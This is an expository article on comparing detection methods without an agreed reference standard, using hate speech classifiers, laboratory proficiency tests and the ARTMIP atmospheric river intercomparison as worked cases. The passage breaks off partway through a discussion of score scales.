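# Comparing detection methods when there is no agreed reference standard

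## What an intercomparison is and why a reference standard can be missing

An intercomparison is a study that applies several methods to the same items under common rules to find where their results agree and differ. Measurement laboratories, climate scientists and medical researchers all run such studies. Developers of artificial intelligence have begun to need them too, because they often have several automatic methods for one task and no trusted list of correct answers. A detector here is any method that decides whether an item belongs to a category, such as a trained classifier, a written rule, a language model that acts as a judge, or a laboratory test. An item is a single thing to be judged, such as a sentence, a model's response, a DNA sequence or a weather map.

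A reader of a German online newspaper commented "stellt das schwein und macht es wie die leute in bolivien!", roughly "corner the pig and do it like the people in Bolivia". HOCON34k, a collection of reader comments with hate speech labels, includes the comment as "non hate speech". *Digital Guardians* (2025), a test of three commercial systems on that collection, disputes the label and classes the comment as hate speech under the collection's own rules. Suppose two detectors disagreed about the comment in the same way. A third detector would add a vote. A person could look up the article to find out who the pig was and what had happened in Bolivia. Someone could also apply a set of labelling rules, but would have to decide whose rules to use. Which of these steps could settle the disagreement depends on why there is no agreed label already.

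### What a reference standard makes possible

Many detectors score each item and flag those that score above a threshold. A detector's flag rate is the share of items it flags. Checking whether the flags are right requires a reference standard, a set of labels that everyone accepts as correct (in medicine, a "gold standard"). The invented counts below, for 1,000 comments, show what such labels make possible.

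| | Hateful in the reference standard | Not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Detector does not flag | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence, the share of items that truly belong to the category, is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The detector flags 80 of the 100 hateful comments, so its sensitivity is 80%. It leaves 855 of the 900 harmless comments unflagged, so its specificity is 95%. Its flag rate is 12.5%. A lower threshold would catch more of the hateful comments but also flag more harmless ones.

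Without the reference standard only the right-hand column remains. The flag rate ties the missing quantities together:

flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

but this is one equation with three unknowns. A flag rate of 12.5% fits the detector in the table. It fits a flawless detector just as well, in a collection where 12.5% of comments are hateful, and also a useless one that flags 125 harmless comments in a collection with no hate speech at all. A second detector on the same comments helps a little. If the two disagree on 60 comments, and each comment has one right answer, then on each of the 60 exactly one detector is wrong, so at least one of the two has made 30 errors or more. The comparison does not show which one, and both may be wrong together on comments where they agree.

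A benchmark scores each detector against a reference standard. *HateBench* (2025), for example, scores hate speech detectors by F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct (0.71 for the detector in the table), and reports that current detectors struggle with hate speech from newer language models. An intercomparison instead scores detectors against each other. It derives from the interlaboratory comparison, in which two or more laboratories test the same or similar items under conditions fixed beforehand. This definition, from ISO 13528, *Statistical methods for use in proficiency testing by interlaboratory comparison* (ISO, 2022), does not require known correct answers.

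A benchmark can rank detectors wrongly if its labels contain mistakes. According to Umemneku, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *A systematic review on Diagnostic Test Evaluation Methodology*, the usual calculation works when the reference standard is flawless, or people are willing to assume it is, and it can be applied to every participant. Suppose the labels miss 10 of the 100 hateful comments and wrongly mark 9 of the 900 harmless ones as hateful. A flawless detector then flags only 90 of the 99 comments labelled hateful, so its measured sensitivity is 91%, while a detector that repeats every mistake in the labels scores 100%.

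### Three reasons for a missing reference

Sometimes the truth exists but nobody can observe it directly. A patient either has tuberculosis or does not, whatever the tests show. Li and Liu (2019), in *Comparison of Two Bayesian Methods*, studied two tests on patients with suspected tuberculosis at the Nanjing Chest Hospital. They estimated the tests' accuracy with Bayesian models, which combine prior estimates with the test results and need no gold standard, then compared the output with the diagnosis at discharge. That diagnosis rests on more evidence than any single test, but doctors can still be mistaken. The problem is common in medicine, and Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, sort the published remedies into four main groups. Latent class models are used in this setting because they treat the true class as unobserved and estimate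 it from the pattern of agreement between tests.

In other cases people could find the correct labels, but doing so costs too much or is dangerous. For *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), two doctoral researchers spent more than 300 person-hours on annotation. To prove by experiment that an unfamiliar DNA sequence encodes a working toxin, someone would have to make the toxin. With enough money or a secure laboratory, researchers could get the missing labels, and sometimes a small labelled sample is enough.

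The remaining reason is that people disagree about what the category is. In medicine, for example, *Bladder pain syndrome*, the protocol for the BRaVADO study, describes a plan to validate simple tests for a condition with no agreed definition. The researchers therefore planned to use an expert panel's consensus diagnosis as the reference. They also kept the tests under study out of the symptom-based diagnosis, because otherwise each test would be judged against a diagnosis it had influenced. This plan gives a workable reference, but a second panel with a different idea of the syndrome could reach different diagnoses, and studying more patients would not show which panel's idea was right.

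A better instrument would reveal the hidden infection, and a bigger budget would pay for the labels, but people who know all the facts can still disagree about what belongs in a category. Suppose someone has found the article and knows exactly whom the writer of the German comment meant. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) gives a language model a written definition of hate speech as content that conveys malevolent intentions toward a group or an individual, motivated by inherent characteristics such as race, religion, disability or social status. The comment is malevolent enough, but nothing in its wording ties the malice to an inherent characteristic of the target. A strict reader of this definition would therefore exclude it, while the HOCON34k rules, as *Digital Guardians* interprets them, include it. Two detectors could each apply a different one of these rules perfectly and disagree without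 either making a mistake. The earlier calculation that 60 disputed comments implied at least 30 errors for at least one detector then fails, because it assumed that each comment had one right answer.

A detector's operational definition is the rule it actually applies, as distinct from the concept its builders had in mind. The threshold is part of that rule, so two copies of one classifier with different thresholds have different operational definitions. Two language models given the same written definition may also have different operational definitions, because the written definition may not be the rule that determines their output. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports an audit of four language-model classifiers on HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech detectors. Each classifier exceeded 0.95 in balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, but their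 standards of evidence varied with the group under attack, so a high score on accepted labels did not establish which rule each classifier applied.

Detectors can disagree because they use different definitions or because some of them make mistakes, and it is harder to say how often each happens. *xList-Hate* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models often disagreed markedly on the same content, and infers that such systems implement no single, stable notion of hate speech. That may well be right, but disagreement alone does not prove it, because models that shared one notion and made different mistakes would disagree too. Both causes can also occur in one dataset. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, some of the disagreements between the two annotators arose because one of them did not know an obscure slur, which a dictionary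 can resolve. Others concerned the intensity of sexual content, and resolving those requires someone to decide on a threshold.

### Key comparisons and proficiency tests

Measurement science has long dealt with missing reference standards, because the national laboratories at the top of the system have no higher laboratory to check them. Trade made the problem pressing, and *Resolution 2 of the 21st CGPM* (CGPM, 1999), from the intergovernmental conference on weights and measures, cited a rapidly growing need to demonstrate that measurements in different countries are equivalent. A mutual recognition arrangement between national laboratories began the same year, and its technical basis is a programme of "key comparisons". The arrangement's database held almost 1,400 key and supplementary comparisons, according to CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group* (2016).

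BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021) sets out the procedure. One laboratory, the pilot institute, either circulates one object or sample among the participants or sends each a separate one. Every participant returns a measured value with its uncertainty. If a result looks anomalous, the pilot institute asks the laboratory to check for numerical errors but withholds the size and direction of the anomaly, so that the laboratory cannot adjust its value toward the others. A laboratory cannot withdraw a result merely because it is discrepant. The pilot institute then calculates a key comparison reference value from the results.

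If the first laboratory's result is x₁ and the reference value is x_ref, the laboratory's deviation is d₁ = x₁ − x_ref. Its "degree of equivalence" consists of this deviation and the deviation's uncertainty at the 95% level. The difference between two laboratories' deviations, d₁ − d₂, equals x₁ − x₂ because the reference value cancels. CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards* (2003) uses this in exceptional cases. When a committee finds a reference value inappropriate for technical reasons, the published result consists only of the differences between pairs of laboratories. An intercomparison of detectors without a reference standard is in much the same position.

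Proficiency tests serve a humbler purpose, to check whether working laboratories are good enough. An organiser distributes samples and compares each result x with an assigned value x_a. Thompson and colleagues (2006), in the *Harmonized Protocol for proficiency testing*, recommend the score

z = (x − x_a) / σ_p

where σ_p is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable for the use of the results. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory; one beyond 3 in either direction calls for action. The assigned value may come from a certified material, from a known amount that the organiser mixed into the sample, or from expert laboratories. Most often it comes from the participants themselves, as a robust average, which means an average that a few wild results cannot drag far. If five laboratories report 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and 14.0, the ordinary mean is 10.84, while the median, the simplest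 robust average, is 10.1.

Such a consensus value is a convention, because different formulas give different values for the same five results and someone has to choose the formula. BIPM has the method agreed in the protocol and says the result "is considered to be" a close approximation of the true value. Possolo (2021), in *CIPM MRA-G-11 v1.2*, explains a task group's proposal to agree in advance only on how to select the formula, then select it once the data are available. The group also suggested recalculating the reference value with each laboratory left out in turn, to show how much each one affects it. CIPM accepts that some participants' results may be closer to the true value than the reference value is.

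This convention can also give the wrong value. Suppose the true concentration is 10, but eight of ten laboratories use a method that loses a fifth of the substance, so they report 8 while the other two report 10. The median is 8. With σ_p at 0.5, the two correct laboratories receive a z of 4 and are asked to look for an error. The text of ISO 13528 that GSO, the standards organisation of the Gulf states, hosts as course material lists this danger among the method's limits, and adds that the stated uncertainty of the consensus will not reflect such a bias. Thompson and colleagues think it rare in practice, except in small populations that use the same method, and they report long experience of consensus values close to reliable independent ones. That experience deserves weight in chemistry, where organisers can check the consensus by adding a known amount to a sample. It applies poorly to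 half a dozen classifiers with overlapping training data, because they resemble a small population that uses the same method.

Thompson and colleagues also address results that form two separate clusters. If independent information, such as details of the laboratories' methods, shows which cluster is right, the organiser uses that one. If not, the organiser sets no consensus value and issues no individual scores for the round. Where a quantity exists only relative to a procedure, they want the assigned value to come from a clearly defined procedure that participants know in advance. For example, the crude fat in an animal feed is whatever a particular solvent extracts under particular conditions, so specifying the procedure settles what is being measured.

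For yes-or-no verdicts from an odd number of detectors, the median is the majority vote. If three of five detectors do not flag the German comment because their builders restricted hate speech to attacks on groups, the vote reflects which definition more builders chose. The two detectors that flagged the comment are then scored as having raised a false alarm.

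## How research groups run a shared comparison: atmospheric rivers

Climate scientists faced the same difficulty when they compared ways of finding atmospheric rivers in weather data, because different detectors had different definitions built in. An atmospheric river is a long, narrow band of moist air that carries water vapour from lower latitudes toward the poles. Where mountains force the air upward, the vapour falls as rain or snow, which can cause floods and landslides but also fills reservoirs and adds to California's mountain snowpack. Shields, Rutz and colleagues (2018), who set out the design of a shared comparison in *Atmospheric River Tracking Method Intercomparison Project (ARTMIP)*, count 10 publications on the subject in its first ten years, in the 1990s, and more than 200 in 2015 alone. The number of detectors grew too, and ARTMIP has since compared more than twenty of them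 on the same data.

### One definition in words, dozens in code

In the American Meteorological Society's glossary, an atmospheric river is a band of air in which water vapour flows strongly in a horizontal direction. The band must be long, narrow and transient, and it usually accompanies a fast low-level wind ahead of a cyclone's cold front. A forecaster can apply that description to a weather map, but a program needs numbers for long, narrow, transient and strong, which the glossary doesn't give. Rutz, Shields and colleagues (2019), in *The Atmospheric River Tracking Method Intercomparison Project (ARTMIP)*, found dozens of quantitative definitions in the literature, and most of the detectors that apply them are older than the glossary entry.

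Most detectors start with strength, which they usually measure as integrated vapour transport (IVT), the flow of water vapour added up through the depth of the atmosphere:

IVT = (1/g) ∫ q V dp

Here q is the humidity (kilograms of vapour per kilogram of air), V the horizontal wind, g the acceleration due to gravity and p the pressure. ARTMIP takes the integral between 1000 hectopascals, near the ground, and 200 hectopascals, high in the atmosphere. An IVT of 250 kg m⁻¹ s⁻¹ means that 250 kilograms of vapour cross each metre of a line perpendicular to the flow every second. A method with an absolute threshold flags any place where IVT reaches a fixed value, such as 250. A relative threshold depends on what is usual at each place, and might be set at the 85th percentile of the local record.

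Builders also choose how to treat shape and duration. In the *3rd ARTMIP Workshop Report*, O'Brien, Payne and colleagues contrast a permissive detector, which requires only an IVT of 250 and a length of 2,000 km, with a restrictive one that requires an IVT of 700, a value that only strong rivers reach. Some detectors treat each moment separately, while others join successive detections into one event and discard it if it is too short-lived.

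Rutz and colleagues mapped the outlines that various detectors produced over the northeastern Pacific for 15 February 2014. Some outlines cover only the strongest flow offshore, some stop just past the coast, and some run deep into the continent. Three detectors that cover the area flagged no river. Such differences affect estimates of how much of a region's rain comes from atmospheric rivers. In three earlier studies, these estimates ranged from about 15% to 35% for southern California and from about 25% to 60% for the coast of Washington state. The studies used different detectors, but they also differed in their weather data, the years they covered and how they assigned rain to a river, so nobody could tell how much of the range came from the detectors.

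### The protocol

ARTMIP removes those other differences. Researchers agreed on the design at a workshop in San Diego in 2017 and tried it on a single month before committing to the full run. Everyone uses MERRA-2, a NASA reanalysis, which combines past observations with a weather model to give values for wind, humidity and other variables at every point on a grid. The data cover January 1980 to June 2017 in three-hour steps, with grid points about 50 km apart. The organisers computed IVT once and gave the result to all participants, because small differences in that calculation could have been mistaken for differences between detectors. They decided against hourly data because the extra detail did not justify the extra computing for the groups.

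Each group then runs its own code and returns a catalogue in a common format, with a 1 for every grid point and time at which its detector finds atmospheric river conditions and a 0 everywhere else. Over 37.5 years, each detector produces about 110,000 maps. The format works equally well for simple threshold rules, programs that follow whole storms, and neural networks. Some detectors cover only one region, so a mask marks where each one applies. Without the mask, a European detector's zeros over the Pacific would be mistaken for findings that no rivers were there.

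All groups, including those that join later, must complete this first tier, which provides a baseline for everything else. In an optional second tier, groups repeat the exercise on other reanalyses and on simulations of past and future climates.

Let R(D, X) be a result, such as the number of atmospheric rivers that reach California in a winter, from detector D on data X. If two independent studies report R(D₁, X₁) and R(D₂, X₂), the difference between their results mixes the effect of the detectors with the effect of the data. If both use the same data X, the difference R(D₁, X) − R(D₂, X) can come only from the detectors, which is why a shared comparison holds the input fixed. That difference may be larger or smaller on other data, so a single common dataset is not enough to show how the detectors differ in general.

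The trial month, February 2017, also included rivers that people had marked by eye. Shields and colleagues state that this human control is not "truth" but one more subjective method, neither better nor worse than the automated detectors. The human control found far more river conditions than most of the detectors did. The organisers suggested that the moisture thresholds behind the human marks, an IVT of 250 or 2 cm of water vapour overhead, might be too permissive for the North Atlantic. If they had treated the human marks as a reference standard, they would have concluded instead that most detectors miss rivers.

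### Agreement on strong rivers, disagreement on weak ones

In the full first tier, Rutz and colleagues found that detectors differed widely on how often atmospheric rivers occur, how long they last and in which season they peak. Detectors with looser criteria found more rivers. Along the west coasts of North America and Europe, the detectors disagreed on the number of rivers but gave similar patterns by latitude, so they largely agreed on where rivers come ashore more or less often. Their patterns were not similar along a line of mountain crests inland.

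Water vapour carries heat toward the poles and releases it when it condenses. In *Constraining Atmospheric River Uncertainty Using Instantaneous Poleward Latent Heat Transport*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2025) measured how much the share of this heat transport attributed to atmospheric rivers depends on the detector. Across seventeen detectors with global coverage, the share ranged from 15% to about 105%. (It can exceed 100% because some air flows back toward the equator and reduces the total.) The field's founding paper, from 1998, had attributed about 90% of the poleward vapour transport outside the tropics to rivers, and later authors widely repeated that figure. The glossary entry also states that vapour transport in the midlatitudes occurs primarily in atmospheric rivers, but whether this is true of poleward transport depends on the detector.

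In the trial month, most detectors flagged a river in southern California on 7 February, but only a handful flagged anything along the coast on 22 and 28 February. *Consensus and Disagreement in Atmospheric River Detection* (2020) applied a majority rule to the global catalogues and obtained a stable map with five hot spots over the oceans outside the tropics. It reports that most of the disagreement worldwide concerns weak features, and that the detectors otherwise agree remarkably well on the area a river covers. The frequencies they report can still differ widely, because a count gives a faint river the same weight as a severe one. The majority map is a convenient baseline, but it depends on which groups submitted a detector.

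The average strength of detected rivers depends partly on how the detector defines a river. Mahesh and colleagues cite estimates of the mean IVT within rivers from 400 to 800 kg m⁻¹ s⁻¹. A detector with a high threshold includes only strong rivers, so its high average is not evidence that it measures strength better.

Rutz and colleagues sorted the detectors by their criteria to explain the spread. The main division is between absolute and relative thresholds. Some relative detectors use the record of each grid point, while others use a single value for a whole region and so behave more like absolute thresholds. Further groupings separate global from regional detectors and permissive from restrictive ones. Results varied less within such groups than across the whole set. That supports the idea that definitions cause much of the disagreement, but the support is weaker than it looks, because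 the range of a few detectors can never exceed the range of the full set, and any grouping would therefore produce some reduction. A stricter test would compare the groups with random groups of the same size. The label "restrictive" was also partly a matter of judgement, and O'Brien and colleagues list a quantitative measure of restrictiveness among the project's unfinished tasks in the workshop report.

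### Moister data and a warmer climate

The second tier changes the input data. Collow, Shields and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of ARTMIP's Tier 2 Reanalysis Intercomparison*, ran eleven detectors on MERRA-2 and two other reanalyses, the European ERA5 and the Japanese JRA-55. All three reconstruct the same past weather, but MERRA-2 contains more water vapour, with a global average about 0.75 kg per square metre higher than ERA5 and about 1 kg higher than JRA-55. Detectors therefore found more rivers in MERRA-2, especially detectors with fixed thresholds. Detectors with relative thresholds gave more consistent results across the three reanalyses. Rivers were narrower in ERA5, which has the finest grid. The detectors also disagreed about when in the year rivers cover the largest area.

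Every reanalysis went through several detectors, so the uncertainty from the choice of detector can be compared with the uncertainty from the choice of reanalysis. According to Zhang (2022), the journal's editor in chief, the choice of detector made more difference. A research group that checks its conclusions on three reanalyses but with only one detector has therefore tested only the smaller source of uncertainty.

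Unintended differences can also enter the comparison easily. Collow and colleagues took IVT directly from the MERRA-2 model, whereas the first tier had computed it from humidity and wind at each level. The same detector can therefore give different catalogues for the same reanalysis in the two tiers. Collow and colleagues ran each detector on the original grid of each reanalysis because converting data to another grid can change what a detector flags.

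A warmer climate has the same kind of effect as a moister reanalysis, but a larger one. Suppose the four highest of ten IVT readings at some place are 210, 240, 260 and 320. With 10% more vapour and the same winds, they become 231, 264, 286 and 352. A fixed threshold of 250 flags two readings before the change and three after it. A relative threshold that flags the top fifth of readings flags two in both climates if the builder recalculates the cut-off from the warmer data. If the builder keeps the old cut-off of 260, the relative threshold behaves like a fixed one and flags three.

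Both counts are valid, but they suit different purposes. A planner designing flood defences for a given volume of water may want the fixed threshold, because more vapour can mean more rain whether or not the storm is unusual for its time. A researcher studying changes in the winds may prefer the relative threshold, which largely removes the effect of the general increase in moisture.

The choice of detector affected the answer to one of the project's main questions. Groups submitted fifteen catalogues for a simulation of the late twentieth century and of the end of the twenty-first under high emissions. O'Brien and colleagues write in the workshop report that most detectors project more rivers reaching western North America, while a few project no change or a slight decrease. Restrictive detectors tended to show little change and permissive ones a large increase. They suggest that restrictive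 detectors may already allow for the extra moisture. That could be right for relative thresholds, but a fixed threshold of 700 is also restrictive and makes no such allowance. Restrictive detectors could also show little change in the number of rivers because they flag few to begin with. Grouping detectors by both threshold type and restrictiveness could separate these explanations.

### Eight experts and a thousand detectors

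Researchers can ask experts when detectors disagree, but experts also differ in how many atmospheric rivers they count. In *Detection of atmospheric rivers with inline uncertainty quantification* (O'Brien, Risser and colleagues, 2020), eight of the co-authors counted the rivers on randomly chosen weather maps from 2008 and 2009 by clicking on each one. The most restrictive expert marked a median of 4 rivers per map and the most permissive a median of 11. On the maps that three experts happened to share, the rivers marked by the restrictive experts were a subset of those marked by the permissive experts. The experts seem to have been looking for the same thing but applying different thresholds.

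The researchers did not average the eight opinions. They built a simple detector with three adjustable settings: the percentile of IVT that a region must exceed, its minimum area, and the width of a filter that suppresses the tropics. With θ for the three settings together and N₁, N₂ and so on for one expert's counts, Bayes' theorem assigns each combination of settings a probability

p(θ | N₁, N₂, …) ∝ p(θ) × L(N₁ | θ) × L(N₂ | θ) × …

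The prior p(θ) treats all combinations within plausible limits as equally likely; for instance, the percentile must lie between the 80th and the 99th. Each factor L is large when the detector's count for a map is close to the expert's. The researchers fitted this model separately for each expert and drew 128 combinations from each fit, which gave 1,024 detectors. They weighted every expert equally, whether the expert had counted rivers on 46 maps or 906, because no physical law determines how many rivers there should be.

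They then used all 1,024 detectors to test whether there are more atmospheric rivers worldwide in El Niño winters, when the tropical Pacific is unusually warm. The correlation between El Niño and the number of rivers ranged from about −0.2 to +0.2. Detectors fitted to the two most restrictive experts mostly gave negative values, and those fitted to three of the more permissive experts gave only positive ones. A team that had relied on one of those three would have confidently concluded that El Niño brings more rivers. Differences between the experts accounted for almost half of the spread in the correlation.

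The calculation covers fewer than forty winters, so a correlation must reach about 0.33 in either direction to pass the usual 5% significance test. All the values are weak, so the experiment gives little reason to believe either answer about El Niño. It does show that an expert's private cut-off can determine the sign of a published result. The fitted detectors match the experts only in the number of rivers, because the fit did not use the positions of the clicks.

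A larger exercise followed at the workshop in October 2019, where more than fifteen participants outlined atmospheric rivers on 660 maps. According to the workshop report, early results suggested that detectors may differ because experts do, but it remained unclear whether the experts differed as much as the detectors. The participants saw only the weather at one moment, not what was normal for the place, so experts who define rivers relative to normal conditions lacked the information to apply their definition. This may have affected the outlines.

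### Advice to users, and a physical limit

ARTMIP has not named a best detector. Shields and colleagues hold that the best choice depends on the scientific question, and the workshop report adds examples. The main suggestions are these:

| Purpose | Suggested detector | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All effects of rivers over land | Permissive | It continues to flag a river after the flow weakens inland |
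| Changes in extreme rivers | Restrictive | It flags only strong ones |
| Case studies, forecasts, present climate | Absolute threshold taken from observations | Its value comes from measured storms |
| Future climates | Relative threshold | Errors in a model's moisture and wind matter less |
| Polar regions | Threshold adapted to cold air | Polar air rarely holds enough vapour to reach midlatitude values |

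This advice works best if users choose a detector before seeing any results, because afterwards they could use the table to justify almost any choice. A user with two purposes may need two detectors, and will then have the problem of reporting two different counts of atmospheric rivers.

Many studies still use a single detector. *Global Evaluation of AI and NWP Precipitation Forecasts During Atmospheric River Events* (2026), which tests machine-learned and conventional rain forecasts, uses one to identify rivers in ERA5. A river can go undetected for up to three hours and still count as the same event if it is then detected for at least six. The paper scores forecasts only over 24-hour windows in which the detector flags a river at every hour. It attributes the gaps to brief failures of the detector, but another detector might have gaps at other times. Weak rivers, on which detectors disagree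 most, are probably also the most likely to be excluded from such a test.

Mahesh and colleagues looked for an upper limit on the heat that atmospheric rivers transport, one that should hold under any reasonable definition. The glossary requires rivers to be transient and to carry a lot of vapour, so for each moment the researchers added up the heat transport by all air that was both moister than normal and moving toward the pole more strongly than normal. Any river that carries vapour poleward should lie within this air, so its heat transport should not exceed that total. They checked the limit against the most permissive rule available, which counts a place as a river if any ARTMIP detector flags it, and the transport stayed just below the limit. At the latitude where it peaks in the northern winter, the limit is about 2.21 petawatts (million billion watts), and they project that it will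 rise by 0.5 petawatts in a warmer climate.

Researchers can use the upper bound to find the most that atmospheric rivers could contribute, without having to choose a detector. It doesn't set a lower bound, so it cannot show that a detector with an estimate of 15% has missed anything. It also excludes vapour that moves from west to east, which counts toward integrated vapour transport (IVT) and can bring heavy rain to a coast.

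A loose definition can also help identify errors. O'Brien, Risser and colleagues noticed that about a fifth of ARTMIP's detectors flagged a large area in the tropics, and argued that these detectors had mistaken the permanent rain belt near the equator for an atmospheric river. The glossary definition supports their argument well, because it requires an atmospheric river to be transient, and a permanent belt fails that requirement under any limit on duration.

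### What other fields can copy

Organisers in any field can follow most of this procedure. They can choose a fixed set of items, do the shared preparation once, test the design on a small sample, and require the same simple output from every group. They can also include human labellers as additional detectors, and repeat the comparison on other data to see whether the differences persist. Grouping detectors by their criteria is harder to copy. The builder of an atmospheric river detector can usually write down its thresholds, but someone who has trained a hate speech classifier on thousands of examples often cannot state the rule it applies.

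ARTMIP also benefits from open data. Anyone can download the weather data and the catalogues, rerun a detector and check a surprising result. A comparison of screening tools for dangerous DNA cannot publish its items as freely, because the list could help someone cause harm. Published test items for language models may end up in the next model's training data, which would make that model's good results on them less meaningful.

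Nobody benefits when a detector misses an atmospheric river, and atmospheric rivers don't adapt to detection thresholds such as 250 kg m⁻¹ s⁻¹, but people who want to post abuse can alter their spelling until a detector stops flagging it. A public catalogue of the items that every detector missed would help them do this. Once they had used it, we could infer little about new comments from the detectors' past agreement.

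## Choosing the test items: hate speech detectors on 1.3 million sentences

ARTMIP's organisers could run every detector on all the weather from 1980 to 2017, but nobody can run hate speech detectors on everything people write. Organisers have to select items, and a different selection can change the results even if the detectors stay the same. A random sample of real traffic shows how often disagreement matters in practice, while sentences built from templates help to show what causes it. Reviewing only disputed items takes less work, but it distorts every rate calculated from them. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran seven detectors on more than 1.3 million sentences built from templates.

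### A random sample of real traffic

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) drew representative samples of 540,000 from all 375 million public tweets posted on 21 September 2022. Three people labelled each tweet under Twitter's own policy on hateful conduct. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of the tweets were hateful. At that rate, a team has to label about 34,500 tweets to find 100 hateful ones.

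False alarms matter far more when hateful tweets are this rare. The invented detector in the first section had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. When 10% of the comments were hateful, 64% of its flags were correct. Among 10,000 tweets, 29 of them hateful, the same detector would flag 23 hateful tweets and about 499 others, so only 4% of its flags would be correct.

The real detectors had this problem too. The best conventional classifier was Perspective, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, and no threshold gave it both few false alarms and few misses. GPT-5.1, a language model from November 2025, caught a large share of the hateful tweets only by flagging many harmless ones. Most false alarms were offensive tweets that didn't attack a protected group. The scores were still useful for ranking. Out of 10,000 tweets, a moderator who read the 320 with the highest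 scores would find about half of the 29 hateful ones.

A random sample contains few examples of anything rare. If one hateful tweet in a hundred attacks a particular small religious group, a random sample of 540,000 tweets will contain about 16 such attacks, too few to compare detectors carefully on that group.

### Disputed items

A team can save labour by having people review only the items on which detectors disagree. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tried this with synthetic images that a written safety policy might prohibit, in *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (2026). A language model proposes a scene where the policy is hard to apply, such as puppies for sale in a vending machine, and an image generator draws it. The classifier under test and three raters then judge the image. If the raters agree with each other but not with the classifier, the image goes into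 the "hard" pool. If the raters split, they see each other's arguments and vote again, and three stronger models settle any split that remains.

There was no disagreement on 347 of the 392 proposals. The raters jointly contradicted the classifier on 7 and split on 38. A second vote settled 27 of those splits, leaving 11 images, or 2.8% of the total, for the stronger models to judge. However, the three raters were separate calls to one model, so an image that this model misunderstands could pass without dispute.

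The images were useful as worked examples in the classifier's prompt. With only the policy in the prompt, the classifier missed 41.3% of the unsafe images in a test set. Adding examples from 350 ordinary images lowered this to 29.7%, and adding examples from 50 hard images lowered it to 24.5%, although the margins of error of the last two figures overlap slightly.

The evidence that people find the same images hard is weaker. Two experts trained in the policy labelled 100 images selected through disagreement and 100 ordinary ones, without knowing which were which or how the models had classified them. The experts disagreed with each other on 24 of the selected images and 17 of the ordinary ones. The 95% interval for this difference runs from −4 to 18 percentage points, so there may be no difference, and Liu and colleagues call the result descriptive. With about 250 images of each kind, the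 interval for the same difference would just have excluded zero.

The test set shows how this kind of selection distorts rates. The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,796 labelled images, without the policy, and kept the 918 that it got wrong. Its error rate was 51% on the full set and is 100% on the retained set by construction. Any other detector will match it or look better on the retained set, even one that makes just as many mistakes on other images.

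Organisers can recover the ordinary rates if they also review a random sample of undisputed items. Suppose two detectors disagree on 500 of 10,000 comments. Reviewers check 100 disputed and 100 undisputed comments, and find the first detector wrong on 40 and 2 of them. Its error rate among the reviewed comments is 21%, but its estimated rate for the whole collection is

0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.9%

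Almost half of that comes from comments that both detectors misclassify. A review of only the disputed comments would have missed those errors.

### A factorial set of sentences

Two real comments about different groups usually also differ in wording, length and topic, so it is hard to tell which difference a detector responded to. A factorial set solves this by including every combination of the options for each part of a sentence. Each of Fasching and Lelkes's hostile sentences begins with "all" or "some", names one of 125 groups and continues with a hostile phrase. It may also end with one of 70 additions: 25 weak incitements, 25 strong ones and 20 specific calls to action. One example is "All conservationists are a plague on society, and we can't let them continue unchecked".

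The paper gives 55 hostile phrases. With 71 possible endings, counting no ending as one of them, that makes 2 × 125 × 55 × 71 = 976,250 sentences. The reported total of 958,500 and the reported 7,668 sentences per group both fit 54 phrases.

The groups include races, religions, sexual orientations and disabilities, but also ideologies, occupations and interest groups, from Lutherans and veterans to anti-vaxxers and Nazis. Some are named neutrally and others by slurs. The researchers added 318,750 positive sentences, such as "All veterans are great people", and 60,000 neutral ones, such as "Some veterans are okay". These controls show whether a detector responds to a group's name even when the rest of the sentence isn't hostile.

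The seven detectors were two dedicated moderation services, four general language models and Perspective. The table gives their average scores on the hostile sentences. The paper gives only a shared range for three of the detectors.

| Detector | What its score expresses | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation endpoint | Confidence that the text is prohibited | 0.943 |
| Mistral Large | Severity, rated from 1 to 10 | 0.797 |
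| DeepSeek V3 | Severity, rated from 1 to 10 | 0.583 to 0.714 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Severity, rated from 1 to 10 | 0.583 to 0.714 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Confidence that the text is prohibited | 0.583 to 0.714 |
| GPT-4o | Severity, rated from 1 to 10 | 0.569 |
| Perspective | Toxicity | 0.514 |

The researchers gave all the language models the same short prompt, requesting a true-or-false verdict and the severity rating. The prompt did not define hate speech, so the main results do not show how much a shared written policy would reduce disagreement between the models. The researchers had first tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences, ten times each. Each model gave nearly the same answers with every prompt, but the models still disagreed with one another, so the choice among these ten prompts explains little of the disagreement.

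Every group appears in the same 7,668 sentence frames, so the effect of a group's name on a detector can be measured by subtracting one group's average score from another's. OpenAI's endpoint averaged 0.814 for hostile sentences about Christians and 0.417 for the same sentences about "woke people", a difference of 0.397. The difference was 0.080 for Perspective and 0.027 for Mistral's endpoint. A likely explanation is that the hate category in OpenAI's written policy lists religion as a protected characteristic but not political outlook.

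### Gaps between scores and gaps between verdicts

The gap between Mistral's endpoint and Perspective is large, at 0.429, but the two scores do not measure the same thing. A language model's rating of 5, which the prompt labels "moderate hate speech", seems to become (5 − 1)/9 = 0.44 when the researchers convert the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. (The reported spreads for three of the models are exact multiples of one ninth, which fits this conversion.) A moderation endpoint that is 95% confident that the same sentence is hate speech gives it 0.95, even though the two detectors may agree entirely about the sentence.

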